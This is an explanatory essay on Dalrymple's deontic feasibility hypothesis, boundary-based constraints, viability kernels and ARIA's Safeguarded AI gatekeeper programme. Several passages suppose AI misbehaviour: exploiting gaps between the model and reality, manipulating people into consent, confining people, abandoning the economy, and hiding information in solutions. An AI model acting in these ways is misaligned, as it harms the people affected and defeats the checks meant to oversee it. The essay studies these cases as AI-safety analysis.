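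### What the hypothesis claims

In one of Dalrymple's analogies, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect a listener's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

The hypothesis concerns features of the path that the world takes over a finite time. Each feature is a number that is 0 if nothing has gone wrong and negative otherwise. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features that people can understand and that meets two conditions:

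- If all the features stay near 0, humanity very probably avoids extinction and comparable disasters.
- Technology within the reach of present science can keep them there with high probability.

The survival condition concerns the choice of constraint set. The feasibility condition resembles the claim that the viability kernel is not empty, but it covers only a finite time and allows a small chance of failure.

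Dalrymple is looking for a property $Q$ that lies between the whole of ethics and bare survival:

$$\text{all principles people would endorse on reflection are met} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the AI does not kill everyone}.$$

He regards $Q$ as a stopgap that would give people time to work out how to build an AI they could trust with more. It would limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living.

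People could instead judge each plan directly. Dalrymple argues that such judgements are inconsistent, and that written laws have done much to reduce harm. He acknowledges that people are bad at checking formal statements even a few hundred lines long. But he hopes the right statement will be compact, and notes that each of the billions of lines of Google's code has been reviewed by at least three people.

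### A world model, a specification and a verified policy

The hypothesis is one part of a larger plan, which works roughly as follows:

1. AI programs help scientists build a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world, which people can understand and check.
2. Other programs help people express their aims and prohibitions in the language of the model.
3. A learning program searches for a policy, and a checker proves how well the policy meets the specification within the model.
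4. Representatives of the people affected decide whether to deploy it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, groups this plan with several related ones. All of them combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model contains many probability distributions instead of a single forecast, and the policy has to pass under all of them. This collection serves the same purpose as the disturbance set $W$, and choosing its size involves the same trade-off. A commenter on Dalrymple's post explains the hope that, for any policy with a hidden harmful effect, at least one distribution would expose it, but also warns that a program able to find such policies would tend to exploit any gap between the model and reality.

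In 2024, Dalrymple turned the plan into a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act only within an agreed specification. If the main policy can't be verified, a backup policy takes over, much as in a safety filter. Neither the thesis nor the version that replaced it in 2026 cites Aubin, but both list barrier methods among the kinds of proof a gatekeeper could use.

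### Boundaries around people

Dalrymple's main candidate for the constraints is a ban on violating *boundaries*, an idea he takes from Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. One way to define a boundary is as a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can't learn anything more about the inside by studying the outside. For a person, the blanket would be roughly the skin and the senses.

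The idea is appealing because a program might be able to find such boundaries in a model of the world without first learning what people care about. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, an online discussion of the idea, quotes Dalrymple as saying that this approach could protect people from violence and pandemics, which cross the boundary from outside, but probably not from cancer, which develops within it.

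In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says he wants to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, on disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding people from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries would not be enough for safety, since clean air and water, for example, would need separate constraints.

### No one's body is entered without consent

The constraint "no one's body is entered without consent" is short and most people would accept it, but a program can apply it only if the state contains the facts needed to decide each case.

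| Event | What decides whether it is a breach |
|---|---|
| A surgeon removes a tumour | Whether the patient agreed to this operation and has not changed their mind |
| Someone breathes out in a shared room | How much carbon dioxide, or how many viruses, count as entering |
| A host serves punch | Whether the guests know that it contains alcohol |
| A doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request | Whether consent can cover death |

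In Dalrymple's example of a surgeon, a program that protected only the patient's physical boundary would stop the scalpel. The program can permit the operation only if the state includes a record of consent, just as the gate on file deletions needed a record of confirmation. The record has to cover what the patient agreed to and whether they understood it. It should also show how the consent was obtained, because a persuasive AI could otherwise satisfy the constraint by talking people into consenting. Critch has suggested "boundary protocols" for permitted crossings. Dalrymple thinks these would be better than plain boundaries but does not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

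A reader of that dialogue asks what amount of a toxin counts. Under the strictest reading, two people who share a room are already in breach because they inhale each other's breath, so the constraint needs a threshold. The reader also asks when a foetus acquires a boundary of its own. Someone has to decide such questions, because measurements can't settle them. The reader suggests following existing law where several boundaries are possible, as with property. This would make a system easier to deploy, but its safe set would differ between countries and change whenever a parliament changed the law.

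Someone also has to judge individual cases. A camera can detect a needle, but it can't show whether an unconscious patient would have agreed to the injection. If a classifier makes that judgement, then, as with the text filters, the guarantee covers only what the classifier labels a breach.

### When nobody can prevent every breach

Suppose the engineers have settled all these questions and start counting breaches from today. The constraint set $K$ contains the states in which no breach has happened since then. The AI chooses the actions, and what other people do is a disturbance.

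If one person can stab another before the AI can intervene, then

$$\forall x \in K,\ \ \forall u \in U(x),\ \ \exists w \in W(x): \quad f(x,u,w) \notin K.$$

The elimination algorithm that found the battery robot's kernel deletes every state in its first pass, so the guaranteed kernel is empty. The refusal rule's test then rejects every action, as it did for the cardholder who already owed $8,000. Bandaging someone, calling an ambulance and doing nothing all fail the test, just as stabbing someone does.

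The car between a wall and a lorry had no safe action because two constraints conflicted. Here, a single constraint is enough to leave the AI with no safe action, because the AI doesn't control everything the constraint covers.

Allowing a small chance of failure doesn't necessarily help. If a town has an average of ten stabbings a year that the AI can't prevent, and they happen independently, the chance of a year without any is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000.

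A sufficiently powerful AI might make the viability kernel non-empty by locking each person in a separate room. That would satisfy the constraint, because confining people this way doesn't involve entering their bodies. The designer would then have to add a constraint on confinement, and probably another on surveillance.

The designer could also leave attackers out of $W$, but the guarantee would then not cover attacks.

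### Counting only the harm the AI causes

A more promising fix is to hold the AI responsible only for its own effects. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example specification that limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed, under the same circumstances, if the AI had done nothing.

To express a strict version of this in viability theory, we can track two worlds that experience the same disturbances. In one, the AI acts. In the other, it always takes the action $u_0$, "do nothing":

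$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_{k+1} = f(y_k, u_0, w_k).$$

The state is now the pair $(x, y)$, and a pair breaks the constraint if someone has suffered a breach in $x$ but not in $y$, so an attack that happens in both worlds no longer counts. The kernel can't be empty, because an AI that does nothing keeps the two worlds identical whatever other people do.

The refusal rule therefore works again, but it may permit very little. Suppose the AI changes a bus timetable, and a passenger who would have safely caught the old bus is attacked while waiting for the new one. Almost any action with wide effects could lead to such harm under some disturbance, so the strict rule would allow little except inaction. The probability limit in Dalrymple's version avoids this, but someone has to choose the limit.

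The definition of "doing nothing" also matters. Suppose an AI has run a city's water supply for twenty years, and nobody else still knows how. If its actions are compared with doing nothing from today onward, switching off the pumps counts as doing nothing and can never be a breach. Switching them off is a breach if the comparison starts before the AI took over, because people would have kept running the pumps themselves.

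In his 2022 plan, Dalrymple proposed scoring the AI only on its own effects for an initial period, while it built planetary-scale infrastructure. After that, every breach would count, whoever caused it. By then the AI would need to be able to prevent almost all breaches, or the viability kernel would be empty again.

### Minimising breaches

If breaches are unavoidable, another option is to minimize their number. This always gives an answer, even when the kernel is empty, but it allows breaches to be traded off instead of prohibiting them.

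In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a critic argues that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right even though it violated his boundaries. A defender of boundaries suggests the theory might have to "minimize net boundary violations", but admits that this comes close to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare. The defender dislikes this result but offers no other solution.

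The trade-offs depend on how the designer adds up the breaches. Suppose a murder scores −10 and a tranquilliser dart scores −1. An AI that can stop a murder by firing a dart at the attacker will do so, since −1 is better than −10. If it can prevent two murders only by killing an innocent person, killing scores −10 and standing by scores −20, so an AI that maximises its total score will kill that person.

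In 2022, Dalrymple suggested a different score for a "night watchman" AI, which would judge an outcome by its worst-off citizen, counting both violated boundaries and access to natural resources. Under this score, both choices in the last example come to −10, so the AI has no reason to kill. But it also has no reason to prevent a second murder once it can't prevent the first. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a 2026 dialogue with an interviewer called Vals, he rejects optimising any single measure of the state of the world.

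### Is any finite list enough?

The critic in the earlier discussion doubts that any finite set of rules could ensure humanity's survival, and cites surgery and the killing of Hitler as examples. In a third example, an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops all maintenance. Everyone dies without the AI having crossed anyone's boundary.

A plain ban on crossing boundaries would forbid some good actions, such as surgery and the killing of Hitler. The ban is stricter than $Q$ should be, since an AI could follow every principle people endorse and still violate the ban. Any cautious safety filter has this kind of drawback. The abandoned economy is a more serious problem for the hypothesis because the AI obeys the constraint and everyone still dies.

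The defender replies that consent makes surgery acceptable. In the case of the abandoned economy, the defender argues that people plan their lives around a promise, so an AI that breaks a promise of support takes something from them and so violates their boundaries. This argument works only if the AI made a promise, and it stretches "boundary" far beyond anything a Markov blanket could identify.

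Dalrymple's own version handles this better because it requires a minimum of resources for everyone. An AI that stopped all maintenance would directly violate that constraint. But with this constraint, doing nothing is no longer always safe. If a drought could leave a region without water whatever the AI did, the kernel would be empty again.

Adding constraints can never enlarge the kernel:

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K_1 \cap K_2) \subseteq \mathrm{Viab}(K_1) \cap \mathrm{Viab}(K_2).$$

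A list may be too short to rule out a catastrophe that nobody thought of, or so long that it is impossible to satisfy. The hypothesis is that some list avoids both problems. The critic's examples count against a list made only of boundaries, but they don't prove that every finite list fails. Nobody seems to have published a complete list for the whole world, so the hypothesis remains untested.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

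ARIA's programme had an easier task. Under its 2024 thesis, guarantees had to cover only one field, such as electricity grids or clinical trials, for a limited time. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA later cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and moved its applied work to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

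Nora Ammann now directs the £59 million programme, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser. The new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by building tools that let AI agents write software and prove it correct. It moved £18 million from training AI systems to building these tools. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and as of September 2026, ARIA was still accepting proposals for cybersecurity projects.

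This change also makes specifications easier to write. Engineers can specify exactly which messages a firewall must block, and a program can read the system's state because it is inside a computer. The constraint on entering bodies has neither advantage. Even so, Ammann's list of open problems includes how the people affected should take part in choosing specifications and acceptable risks.

In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple says the original plan is no longer politically feasible because it needed every major developer to cooperate. He now puts more hope in AI systems that have good values and can prove things to one another. He still considers the plan technically possible for tasks where people can reliably check the definition of a hazard.

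For the safest version, he would isolate a superintelligent AI and give it only problems with a single correct answer, so that it could not hide anything in its choice of solution. Even designing a protective mask would take perhaps 50 ranked criteria, most of them only to break ties. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly produce 5 to 12% of GDP.
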